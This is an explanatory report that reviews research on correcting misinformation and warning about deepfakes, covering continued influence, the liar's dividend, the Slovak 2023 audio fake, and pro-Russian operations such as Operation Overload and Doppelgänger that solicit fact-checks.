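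Other research also gives little support for a familiarity backfire. A 2017 study led by Sara Pluviano reported one for vaccine myths, but Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to replicate it. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the research in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*. According to the summary in *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory*, they concluded that the effect is not robust and that study design often produces it. When a study measures belief unreliably, people who score unusually low the first time tend to score nearer the average the second time, whatever they read in between. Without a control group, researchers can mistake this rise for a correction backfiring.

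### What a correction leaves behind

Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, with 939 people, shows how a correction affects belief in false claims and how quickly that effect fades. The figures are average belief ratings from 0 to 10.

| What participants had seen | Tested at once | Tested a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Neither claim nor fact-check | 4.29 | – |
| Claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| Fact-check only | 2.37 | 3.99 |
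| Claim, then fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |

The fact-check lowered belief by about two points among people who had seen the claim. A week later the effect was still 1.2 points, mainly because belief had risen among people who had seen only the claim. Without the fact-check, everyone who saw the claim would have been in that group. If a fake is released the night before a vote, a correction published that evening would still have close to its full effect when people voted.

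In this experiment, people who saw a claim and its correction ended up believing the claim no more than people who had seen neither, so by that standard the claims had no continued influence. But the claims had appeared as unverified posts, which few people had much reason to believe in the first place. Prike and colleagues instead put false causes in news reports. Immediately after reading, people who had read both a false cause and its correction relied on the false cause more than people who had read only the correction, by 0.37 of a standard deviation. A week later the gap was too small to detect.

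Psychologists explain continued influence in two ways. One is that people want a complete explanation of an event. If the winger did not fail a drug test, the reader does not know why he is missing, and the discredited reason is the only one available. The other is that memory holds both the claim and its correction, but the claim comes back automatically while the correction takes effort to retrieve. Both would help explain why corrections that supply the true cause work better than bare denials.

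### Warnings on some fakes and not others

Fact-checkers cannot examine everything, and their silence about an item can also affect belief. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed first that a perfectly rational reader would respond to it. Their model allows for mistakes by fact-checkers, but a simpler version makes the point. Let p be the probability a reader gives to a headline being true before looking for a tag, and c the chance that fact-checkers have examined it. Suppose that they never make mistakes and tag every false headline they examine. A true headline then never carries a tag, and a false one escapes with probability 1 − c. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an untagged headline is true is:

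p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

If p is 0.3 and fact-checkers examine half of all headlines, this comes to 0.46, so the missing tag makes the headline noticeably more credible. If they examine only one in twenty, it is 0.31, and the missing tag makes almost no difference. The effect should therefore be strongest where readers believe checking is thorough.

In the first of two experiments, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, 12 of them false. Some participants saw a "Disputed" tag on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, these participants gave the tagged false headlines an average rating of 0.187 and the untagged false ones 0.229. A group that saw no tags gave the false headlines an average of 0.220. When the researchers asked some participants about the untagged headlines, 21.5% thought those headlines had been checked and verified.

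A second experiment, with 1,568 people who sometimes share political content, used a much plainer red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. People would have shared 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in a group that saw no stamps. When the researchers also stamped checked true headlines "TRUE", the increase for unstamped false headlines disappeared, as the model predicts, because an unmarked headline was now clearly unchecked.

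In both experiments, warnings reduced belief in false headlines, or willingness to share them, on average across tagged and untagged items. The formula gives the same answer for any value of c above zero. The narrower risk for a newsroom is that readers who know it debunks fake clips may assume that a clip it has not mentioned is genuine.

### Videos that viewers know are fake

Nearly all of this evidence concerns text. Watching a deepfake feels like seeing the event in person, so a warning may work less well on it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Two of their experiments used a clip that closely resembles the mayoral example, in which a local government official, secretly filmed in a bar, appears to admit that he took a bribe. They made the clip themselves so that nobody could have seen it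 before. A third experiment used a synthetic video of a vegan influencer admitting that she had been seen eating meat.

Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group in the bribery experiments saw a genuine version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with the midpoint labelled "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake.

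In the first experiment, with 175 people, the control group averaged −0.40 and the warned group 0.87. In the second, with 275 people, the averages were −0.29 for the control group, 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 for people who saw it with one. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the clip's influence.

Participants also explained their answers. The next table gives the share who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

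| Experiment | Control video | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Warned and convinced it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | 12.0% | – | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 2: bribe | 10.4% | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| 3: eating meat | – | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

The last column is the most troubling. It covers only people who accepted that the video was a deepfake, and about half of them still relied on it. In the second experiment, some of these people had read only a general notice that deepfakes exist. Such notices also reduce trust in genuine footage. These groups had only 30 to 52 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the result recurred with a different story and a different way of making the fake.

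Some of this influence may come from the set-up. Participants knew the official was fictional, so they may have answered as filmgoers do when they think a character is guilty of murder while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. Participants were also warned only that the video was fake, and a person can be guilty of something even if a video of them confessing to it is fake. Real voters would know more about the candidate and would probably have heard her denial.

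*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) addressed one of these objections and used much larger samples, with 1,250 people in each of two experiments. Participants read a file on an invented hit-and-run, and most then watched a synthetic witness name a local politician as the driver. An explicit warning that the content was "likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt in both experiments, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had read only the file did.

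In the second experiment, a voiceover also introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction only about halved the clip's effect, compared with an unwarned clip of the respected doctor. In practice, discrediting the speaker would also be unfair to any real person whose face the forger had used. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation persisted because the file offered no other suspect, leaving the gap in the story that the first explanation of continued influence predicts.

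Research on other AI-generated material has found similar results. Clark and Lewandowsky cite studies in which warnings did not significantly reduce the persuasiveness of political messages tailored to the recipient, or people's willingness to follow a language model's moral advice. In another study they cite, labels lowered belief in AI-generated posts but barely changed whether people said they would engage with them. Spearing and colleagues describe a more hopeful result. Warning readers that generative AI makes mistakes did not by itself stop a misleading AI-written article from affecting their reasoning, but the warning combined with a later correction removed the article's effect completely.

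Neither deepfake study included a group that read a description of the video along with the same warning, so it is unclear how much of the remaining influence comes from watching the clip and how much from simply hearing the accusation.

### How much belief a correction adds and removes

The best estimate is that a clear text correction creates almost no new belief in people who have never met the claim. In Ecker and colleagues' experiments, the effect a week later ranged from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 0.3 on a ten-point scale. The reductions probably do not carry over to a fake about a real person. People who had never met the experiments' trivia claims still rated them about 4.4 out of 10, so a correction had plenty of belief to remove, whereas someone who has never heard a false claim that a candidate took a bribe presumably starts much lower. A cautious editor would assume that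 a correction adds 0 to 0.3 points of belief for each newcomer who reads it from a source they trust, and more if they distrust the source.

In the same experiments, a correction lowered belief by 1.7 to 2.0 points immediately and by 0.3 to 1.2 points a week later among people who had already seen the claim. The effect of Prike and colleagues' news reports shrank similarly, from 0.89 of a standard deviation to 0.39.

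On present evidence, showing newcomers a fake with a warning could create several times as much false belief per person as telling them about it in a text correction. In the two bribery experiments, warned viewers rated the official 0.9 to 1.3 points guiltier than the control group did on a scale spanning six points, which is equivalent to about 1.5 to 2.1 points out of ten. The conversion is rough because participants rated guilt, not belief in a trivial fact, and did so immediately after watching. The true figure may be lower because the set-up was artificial.

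## What warnings about deepfakes do to trust in genuine footage

Coverage of fakes can do harm even if nobody believes the fakes. Suppose the recording of the mayoral candidate admitting to a bribe is genuine. She says it was AI-generated, and voters who have spent months reading how easily anyone can clone a voice find her denial plausible. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) named her advantage the liar's dividend, meaning the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, they argue that the dividend grows as the public becomes more aware of deepfakes.

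Even an accurate story about deepfakes could give liars some help, but only if warnings make people doubt genuine recordings and liars gain from that doubt. Researchers have tested these two claims separately.

### General warnings and genuine videos

In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an early experiment on how deepfakes affect trust. They used a video that BuzzFeed had made as a public warning, in which a synthetic Barack Obama calls Donald Trump an insulting name before a split screen shows the comedian Jordan Peele supplying the voice. Each of 2,005 British adults saw four seconds of the insult alone, 26 seconds ending with it, or the full 70 seconds with the reveal. The researchers then asked them whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

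Between 15% and 17% of each group said yes, so the deceptive cuts fooled no more people than the version with the reveal. But they left more people unsure. Among those who saw a deceptive cut, 35% to 37% answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal.

People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, by about 0.18 points on a four-point scale. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes reduce trust by creating uncertainty. The link between uncertainty and lower trust is less secure, because people who answer "I don't know" may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. The average loss of trust through this route was also tiny, at 0.015 points, because the deceptive cuts made only some viewers unsure. Chadwick (2020) complained in *New article*, a post on his website, that the *Washington Post*'s headline for the researchers' own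 summary "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested warnings about deepfakes. They had searched five popular American news sites and found that about 62% of the articles returned for "deepfake" also contained words such as "threat", "danger" or "worried". For their experiments they wrote a warning in the same tone, which told people that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes because they could convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The warning gave no advice on how to recognise a deepfake.

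In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it, and half of each group saw the warning above the clip. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that a computer had faked or manipulated the video, from −3 to +3. The warning raised suspicion of the deepfake by 0.5 points and of the real video by 0.73. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the warning made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the videos apart.

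In the second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues showed a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney to 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican. In the clip, he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Of those given the warning, 34.6% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who were not. The share who said Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion was also 14.1 percentage points lower in the warned group.

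Ternovski and colleagues chose a clip that would surprise viewers, which probably made the warning more effective than it would be on an ordinary speech. The warning also appeared directly above the video, whereas most people read about deepfakes days or months before they see a doubtful clip. None of the warnings came from a news outlet, and the researchers did not measure how long the suspicion lasted. They caution against applying the result to every kind of information about deepfakes.

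A third of viewers rejected a genuine debate clip, a level of doubt far out of proportion to the risk. In the Canadian election data, AI-generated images received only 0.5% of views on X. The share for video in another country may differ, but not by enough to justify that much doubt.

### What politicians gain by calling a true story fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured how much politicians benefit from lying about a real scandal, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. In most of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely called the story misinformation. The false claim either stressed that nobody can know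 what is true any more or blamed the politician's opponents to rally supporters.

When the story was in writing, both false claims raised support for the politician, by 0.17 standard deviations when he appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when he blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read only the story said they would not support him, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read one of the false claims. The claims won over independents and even some supporters of the other party.

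The same claims mostly failed against video. Appealing to uncertainty did not help in either of the two experiments that used video. Blaming opponents did not help in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022.

Schiff and colleagues suggest that people think video is harder to fake and therefore harder to explain away. The wording may also have mattered, because the politician in the written scandal only had to deny a story, while the one in the video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, which is harder to believe.

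The researchers could not establish why blaming opponents worked against video the second time. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, which would fit Chesney and Citron's prediction. But the second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different survey panel. One positive result in four tests is weak evidence either way. All of the data also predate the spread of realistic AI video generators, so genuine video is probably less effective against false denials now.

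It is also unclear how much of the dividend depends on deepfakes. In another of the experiments, calling the story misinformation gained the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising did, but not significantly more than a flat denial. The dividend may therefore be a benefit of lying that existed before deepfakes.

More encouragingly, false claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim removed the small gain in support the claim had produced. A newsroom that has confirmed a recording therefore has good reason to say so prominently and explain how it knows.

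### Real recordings that people called fake

Denials of this kind are common outside the laboratory. In September 2025 reporters asked Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing a black bag out of an upper window of the White House. He said it was probably AI-generated, although the White House had already told journalists that the video was genuine and showed a contractor doing maintenance while the president was away. He added that when something really bad happens, he might have to "just blame AI".

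Journalists settled that case by asking the people responsible for the building, who had no reason to confirm an embarrassing video unless it was real. Forensic analysis usually gives weaker evidence. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping, to get them thrown off their squad, and the story made national news. Video forensics experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the *Washington Post* reported that prosecutors could not prove the claim. Ternovski and colleagues note that the officer who made the arrest said he had relied on his "naked eye". Forensic tests can miss manipulation, so even when they find none, a newsroom also needs the original file, a witness or a second recording from another angle.

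Proof that footage is genuine may not persuade everyone, because an accusation of fakery often expresses distrust of whoever is telling the story. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, sorted comments under political tweets and used a single distrust label for doubts about the footage and doubts about the wider narrative. Another label covered commenters who thought it irrelevant whether the footage was real.

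Calling a video a deepfake can be dangerous where trust in a government is already low. Schiff and colleagues cite a case in Gabon where an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup.

### The Slovak recording of 2023

General alarm about deepfakes comes partly from stories about what particular fakes achieved, and the Slovak story is among those journalists have told most often. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*. The conversation had never happened, and both quickly said so.

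The recording spread on social networks and by chain email, and tens of thousands of people heard it, according to Kőváry Sólymos (2023) in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*. It appeared during Slovakia's pre-election media blackout. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with more than 10,000 Telegram followers, posted a link to it. Finding the original source with certainty is almost impossible, according to the International Press Institute's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse*.

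Šimečka's party lost to the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. *The Times* of London asked whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes". The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated as fact that a digitally altered video "swung a recent national election".

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) found this claim reductive in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. Much of the speculation rested on Šimečka's apparent lead in the exit polls, but De Nadal and Jančárik point out that distrustful Fico voters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated Fico's support. Exit polls are also poor evidence because they ask people how they have just voted. If the recording had changed votes, the polls should already have reflected that.

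Fico also had a receptive audience. Pro-Kremlin websites and accounts had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, and almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as their traditional Slavic brother. Only 18% trusted their government before the election. More than half believed false stories about election manipulation, so the recording matched what many of its listeners already believed.

The final margin was about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes. Even if every persuaded listener had switched from Šimečka's party to Fico's, the recording would have needed to persuade about 74,000 people to account for that margin. That is unlikely given an audience in the tens of thousands, although nobody can count everyone who heard it through private messages and email.

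De Nadal and Jančárik do not estimate the recording's effect on the vote, so they cannot rule out a small one. They also warn against dismissing the recording, because studies that find little misinformation online may miss what circulates in private messages, and because prominent Slovak politicians shared it. But the evidence never supported the claim that the recording decided the election. Readers who accepted that claim came away believing that a single clip can overturn a national vote, the kind of exaggerated warning that Ternovski and colleagues tested.

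### Alarm and trust in the news

Stories warning about deepfakes reach people who are already worried. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an eight-country survey in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content.

Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Generative AI and Disinformation* that negative coverage of generative AI increases trust in journalism because it makes people unsure what else they can believe. Experiments reported in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* give this some support. Coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more.

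*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports the most informative test, a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that measured readers' behavior as well as their stated views. Some readers, chosen at random, took a quiz that showed how hard it is to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Their concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1. Yet their daily visits to its website and app rose by 2.5% immediately afterward. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher in this group, which cut subscriber losses by about a third.

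People may value a newspaper's checking more when they trust everything less. This would give newspapers a commercial reason to frighten readers about fakes, even when the warnings reduce trust. The benefit may also be limited to people who already read a reputable newspaper, while those with no outlet to turn to may just become more doubtful.

### Warnings that teach people something

Journalists still have reason to report on deepfakes, because readers who have never heard of AI-generated video cannot suspect that a clip is AI-generated. Critics of general warnings therefore ask whether more specific ones could help people spot fakes without making them doubt genuine footage.

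Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons. After careless responses were excluded, 1,112 American participants remained, and each judged ten AI-generated and five real images. One group read tips describing typical errors, such as merged fingers, shadows that don't match the light and unreadable text. Another group saw the same tips with an example image for each.

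| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real images recognised | Fakes recognised two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game of finding errors | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Explanation of how image generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

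Only the two sets of tips significantly improved detection of fakes, while the explanation of how generators work, which many news features offer, did not. Two weeks later, no group did significantly better than people who had received no lesson, but fewer participants had returned, so a small lasting benefit may have gone undetected.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that the tips maintained trust in real images, but their test for harm was inconclusive for every lesson. For the tips with example images, the results were compatible with anything from a slight gain in recognising real pictures to a loss of nine percentage points.

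A small loss would matter because most pictures people see are real. Suppose someone judges 1,000 images, five of them AI-generated, which matches the share of views in the Canadian data. Based on the averages in the table, the tips with example images would help them catch less than one more fake and lead them to doubt about 40 more real pictures. People do not examine every picture this closely, and the fall in the table could be due to chance. But if the fall is real and the two kinds of error are equally bad, these tips do more good than harm only when the share of fake images reaches nearly a quarter, or about 12% for the written tips alone.

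Tips are therefore more useful when attached to a particular suspicious clip than when given as general advice about everything online. This fits both the evidence on correcting individual fakes and the Obama experiment, in which people who saw how the fake worked were less uncertain than people who saw only the fake.

Written information and interactive games also made people better at spotting political deepfakes, one of the researchers behind a study of them writes in The Conway Daily Sun. But advice about visible errors goes out of date. As AI-generated media improve, people's accuracy in controlled experiments often approaches chance, according to the review of earlier research in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). Geissler and colleagues drew some of their test images from the generators Midjourney and DALL-E 3, and a reader who learned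 to count fingers on those may wrongly trust a newer fake with perfect hands. Ternovski and colleagues suggest teaching people to look at the context of a video, such as its source. This should remain useful however realistic fakes become, although it takes more effort than looking for visible errors.

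## Influence operations that want to be debunked

In the mayoral example, a reader sent the clip to the regional newspaper. If that reader made the clip, or works for the person who did, he may have wanted the newspaper to publish a correction. Influence operations are coordinated, usually covert efforts to shape opinion, often by a state or its contractors. Some of them send their own fakes to fact-checkers and ask for a verdict. The operators gain from a debunk even if it convinces every reader, because it takes the fake to a new audience and gives them a story in a real news outlet to show their employers. Editors therefore have a reason to hesitate even though corrections rarely add to false belief.

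George Lincoln Rockwell needed uniforms and a picket line to make newspapers notice him. An operator today can send an email.

### How Operation Overload solicits fact-checks

The best-documented case is a pro-Russian campaign named in CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024). The Finnish organisation investigated it with support from the group Reset.Tech, and more than 20 fact-checking organisations shared material they had received. Agence France-Presse and the research group Antibot4Navalny had already described part of the campaign on X as Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls, and many researchers still use that name.

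The campaign works in four steps.

1. *Fabrication*: the operators make a false screenshot, a picture of graffiti that nobody painted, or a short video carrying a real broadcaster's logo.
2. *Planting*: they post the item through many accounts on Telegram and X and put it on websites they control.
3. *Requests*: they tag journalists and fact-checkers on X, reply to their posts, and email them links to the planted copies, asking them to check whether the item is real.
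4. *Publication*: if a newsroom debunks the item, its readers hear the claim, and the operators have coverage they could not have bought.

The planting matters because editors often wait until a fake is spreading before they write about it. A journalist who follows the links in the email finds the item in several places and may conclude that the public is already talking about it. CheckFirst's co-founder Guillaume Kuster cites messages claiming that a picture of graffiti is going viral on X, or that a video has appeared on "many websites", when the senders produced all of it themselves.

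By early June 2024, the operators had targeted more than 800 organisations with nearly 2,400 tweets and over 200 emails. CheckFirst also found more than 250 fact-checks or debunks that mentioned the fakes, and concluded that the operation had achieved its goals in its first months. However, some fact-checkers would probably have found the fakes without the tweets or emails, and the number of articles does not measure how many people read them.

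CheckFirst identified two goals of the operation, gaining publicity and using up fact-checkers' time. The second gave the operation its name. A newsroom that investigates a fake and then decides not to write about it denies the operators publicity but still loses the time it spent checking. Staff who recognise the email as part of the campaign before they start checking avoid both the publicity and the lost time.

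### Two fakes a day and few viewers

Researchers have tracked the operation since then, and its output has stayed high. The third report in CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* series, published in mid-2025, describes a campaign that had spread to Bluesky and TikTok and impersonated more than 180 people and institutions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, sampled the operation's posts in the first quarter of 2025 for *Stolen voices* (2025). *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (2026), by Julia Smirnova and Anna Meyer of the research centre CeMAS, follows the operation in Germany in the weeks before the 2026 state elections.

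| Period | Researchers | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2024 | CheckFirst | Over 800 organisations targeted, nearly 2,400 tweets, over 200 emails, over 250 fact-checks |
| September 2024 to mid-2025 | CheckFirst | Nearly 600 different fakes, over 700 emails |
| January to March 2025 | ISD | 135 items on X, aimed at 10 countries |
| 30 June to 28 August 2026 | CeMAS | 141 videos about elections in Germany |

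The rows count different things, so they cannot show whether the operation grew. But they suggest that the operators produce about two new fakes a day, and in the summer of 2026 they produced that many for Germany alone. The videos for Germany falsely accused 53 politicians from five parties of wrongdoing, including murder, corruption and fraud.

Only one of the 135 items in ISD's sample drew substantial attention from real users. That item, a fabricated news video about American aid money, passed 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it and other prominent accounts with no connection to the campaign reshared it. The other items relied on a network of bots, which was identifiable because every like and share came within a minute of posting.

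The exception spread as Goel and colleagues' data on Twitter would predict. A newsroom that ignored all 135 items would have been wrong about that one. A famous account sharing it would have been a visible sign, although a correction is already late by then. The sample is limited because ISD found the posts by searching for the operation's usual subjects, X had deleted some before anyone recorded them, and the view counts leave out Telegram and Bluesky.

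Three months later the operators were doing worse. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) found that X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and that TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. The remaining posts got no notable engagement from real people. Some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which usually means someone bought or automated the likes.

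In autumn 2026 the operation turned to new elections. Lautman (2026), in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, described 16 videos that added CNN's logo and altered speech to genuine footage of American celebrities. *Inside Russia's Matryoshka Campaign, Designed to Sway Spanish Voters Ahead of Elections*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes similar work aimed at Spain. According to the headline of NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, Russian impersonation of news organisations rose by 850% in a year. Such figures measure the operators' effort, but readers can easily mistake them for a measure of how many people the fakes reached.

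### What the operators tell their employers

People who send fakes to fact-checkers may want publicity, or they may only want to waste the fact-checkers' time. Better evidence about motive comes from inside the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow contractor. In 2022, SDA and another firm, Struktura, began a campaign that Western researchers named Doppelgänger. It copied the websites of newspapers such as *Bild* and the *Washington Post*. Each copy carried one planted story, and its other links led to the real newspaper. Fake accounts then linked to the copies in social media comments.

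Researchers suspect, but have not proved, that the SDA is also connected to Operation Overload. Smirnova and Meyer note that Overload and Doppelgänger overlap in tactics and distribution networks, and that a Telegram channel that spread Overload's fakes appears in a leaked presentation by another entity. The SDA's files mention that entity's disinformation work for the Russian Presidential Administration. The SDA's documents are therefore direct evidence about Doppelgänger but only indirect evidence about Overload.

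In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 SDA files to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the Baltic news site Delfi. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the files and discussed them on a podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the firm's work. Staff translated extracts from Western coverage into Russian and added the outlets' logos. In some documents they boasted of the exposure before giving any figures for what the firm had done. The first sentence of a promotional video for the Presidential Administration mentioned the exposure and the name Doppelgänger.

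Rid argues that the SDA's most important audience is its client, because the client pays. In his view, anxious Western coverage was the biggest boost the campaign received. He adds that Cold War intelligence officers also exaggerated their results to win money and promotion. Those officers tried to trick journalists into printing forgeries, whereas the SDA copied news sites and spread the copies itself, reaching a tiny fraction of a real newspaper's audience. With so few readers of its own, the SDA has an obvious reason to show its client press coverage as evidence of impact.

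*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study by two Lund University researchers, reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 leaked SDA documents, probably the same files. It found that some Western analyses had overestimated Doppelgänger's impact and that the SDA had exploited countermeasures against the operation to strengthen its own position. Those countermeasures include more than news stories, so the finding is not specifically about journalism. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency published the study jointly with the university, and the agency says in the preface that it does not necessarily share all of the researchers' suggestions.

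*Putin's “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet *The Insider*, draws on a newer set of files, hacked correspondence between SDA staff and the Presidential Administration. The staff kept a folder of publications about the Doppelgänger group's work, intended for the Administration. It included reposts of an invented story about a yacht belonging to Ukraine's president, along with attempts to debunk the story. JD Vance, then a senator, had alluded to such a yacht on a podcast within weeks of the story's appearance.

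The folder shows that staff thought debunks were worth presenting to their client, but not that staff or the client valued a debunk as highly as a repost by an American politician. The SDA may also have claimed credit in it for work that was not its own. Two years earlier, Rid had said that the yacht theme did not appear to have originated with Russian organisations, which tend to amplify suspicions already present in American debate. He concluded that the SDA's internal claims were too careless to prove even that it had done what it took credit for.

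This carelessness weakens the case for press restraint, because a contractor willing to claim other people's work can fill a report to its client without any press coverage. Real clippings from well-known outlets are presumably more persuasive than bare assertions, which would explain why staff bothered to translate them. But the files record how the firm advertised itself, so they cannot show how much less money it would have received if fewer journalists had written about it. Lyndell judges that the team has failed more often than it has succeeded.

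### What exposure has achieved

Exposure has also hurt these operations. Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024), researchers at the Brussels-based EU DisinfoLab, reviewed two years of action against Doppelgänger. They found that news outlets disclosed the campaign first, civil society groups followed, and their investigations led to takedowns by platforms and to public attribution. In July 2023 the European Union sanctioned seven people and five organisations, including the SDA and Struktura, and the United States sanctioned those two firms in March 2024. *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Le Monde* and *Le Parisien* used domain name procedures to take control of web addresses that imitated theirs.

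These measures slowed the campaign but did not stop it. The operators evaded the sanctions, hid themselves better, and eventually spread even more links and advertisements. Miguel and colleagues write that defenders managed to "wound but not kill the operation", and that each exposure uses up small organisations' budgets and can put researchers at risk. VSquare, an investigative outlet, describes a newer cache of documents that connects the SDA, by then under American, British and EU sanctions, to a provocation for which a Serbian court convicted three men.

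Nearly all of these gains came from exposing the people, companies and web addresses behind the fakes. A sanctions committee needs to know who runs a campaign, and a domain registry needs to know which address imitates a newspaper, but neither needs an article explaining that a quotation was invented. Investigators can also give much of this information to platforms privately, although governments usually have to justify sanctions in public.

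Exposure may have helped fact-checkers most. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports interviews with fact-checkers in Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia. Jordi Ilić of the Croatian organisation Faktograf said the first few emails looked like legitimate inquiries, until suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups began to arrive. Vesna Radojević of Raskrikavanje in Serbia came to recognise the emails' formulaic style, with strong words such as "scandal" and "shock", attached photographs, many links, and English instead of the local language. Once fact-checking organisations had warned each other, staff learned to ignore the messages.

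This is the testimony of a few people in one region, none of whom counted the hours saved. It also doesn't show that publicity was responsible, since much of the warning went through professional networks the public doesn't see. Newsrooms outside those networks may still take the emails seriously. Radojević also worries that staff who have received months of harmless links will one day click on one that installs spyware.

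Private warnings can give fact-checkers much of the benefit of public exposure while leaving the operators little coverage to collect. Public reports are still needed to reach everyone else, including smaller newsrooms, voters and the people whose voices the operators clone.

### Covering the campaign instead of the claim

Researchers who follow Operation Overload now advise journalists to write about it differently, and in some cases less often. CheckFirst warns that reporting isolated fakes can amplify them and asks reporters to always identify the wider campaign. ISD recommends covering the operation only if a fake gains notable engagement from real users, the operators change tactics, or a large dataset reveals patterns that would help platforms and users spot the content. ISD prioritizes disrupting operations with little reach over exposing them.

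ISD had already publicised the campaign when it gave this advice. The *Washington Post* had covered ISD's analysis of the first quarter, and the dispatch that recommends restraint uses the operation's posts as illustrations. Following the advice also requires continued monitoring, because nobody can tell whether a fake has a real audience without tracking it.

Instead of publishing separate fact-checks, several organisations can combine the fakes they have received into one pooled debunk. CheckFirst's first report worked this way. In Germany in 2026, Antibot4Navalny gave its data to news organisations, which reported on the campaign against the state elections, and the domestic intelligence service issued a warning. Smirnova and Meyer then summarised 141 videos by type of accusation. A voter who reads such a summary learns that short videos with a broadcaster's logo are accusing state politicians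 of serious crimes, and that these accusations are false. This also helps the voter judge the next video of this kind, which a debunk of a single clip would not.

An account that covers many fake videos together serves some people badly. Someone who has already watched one of the videos wants to know about that one, and the politician in it may want her name cleared. Evidence on general warnings also suggests that telling people that fakes carry Deutsche Welle's logo could make them doubt its genuine clips. Journalists can limit this by giving readers a way to check a clip, such as looking for it on the broadcaster's own site.

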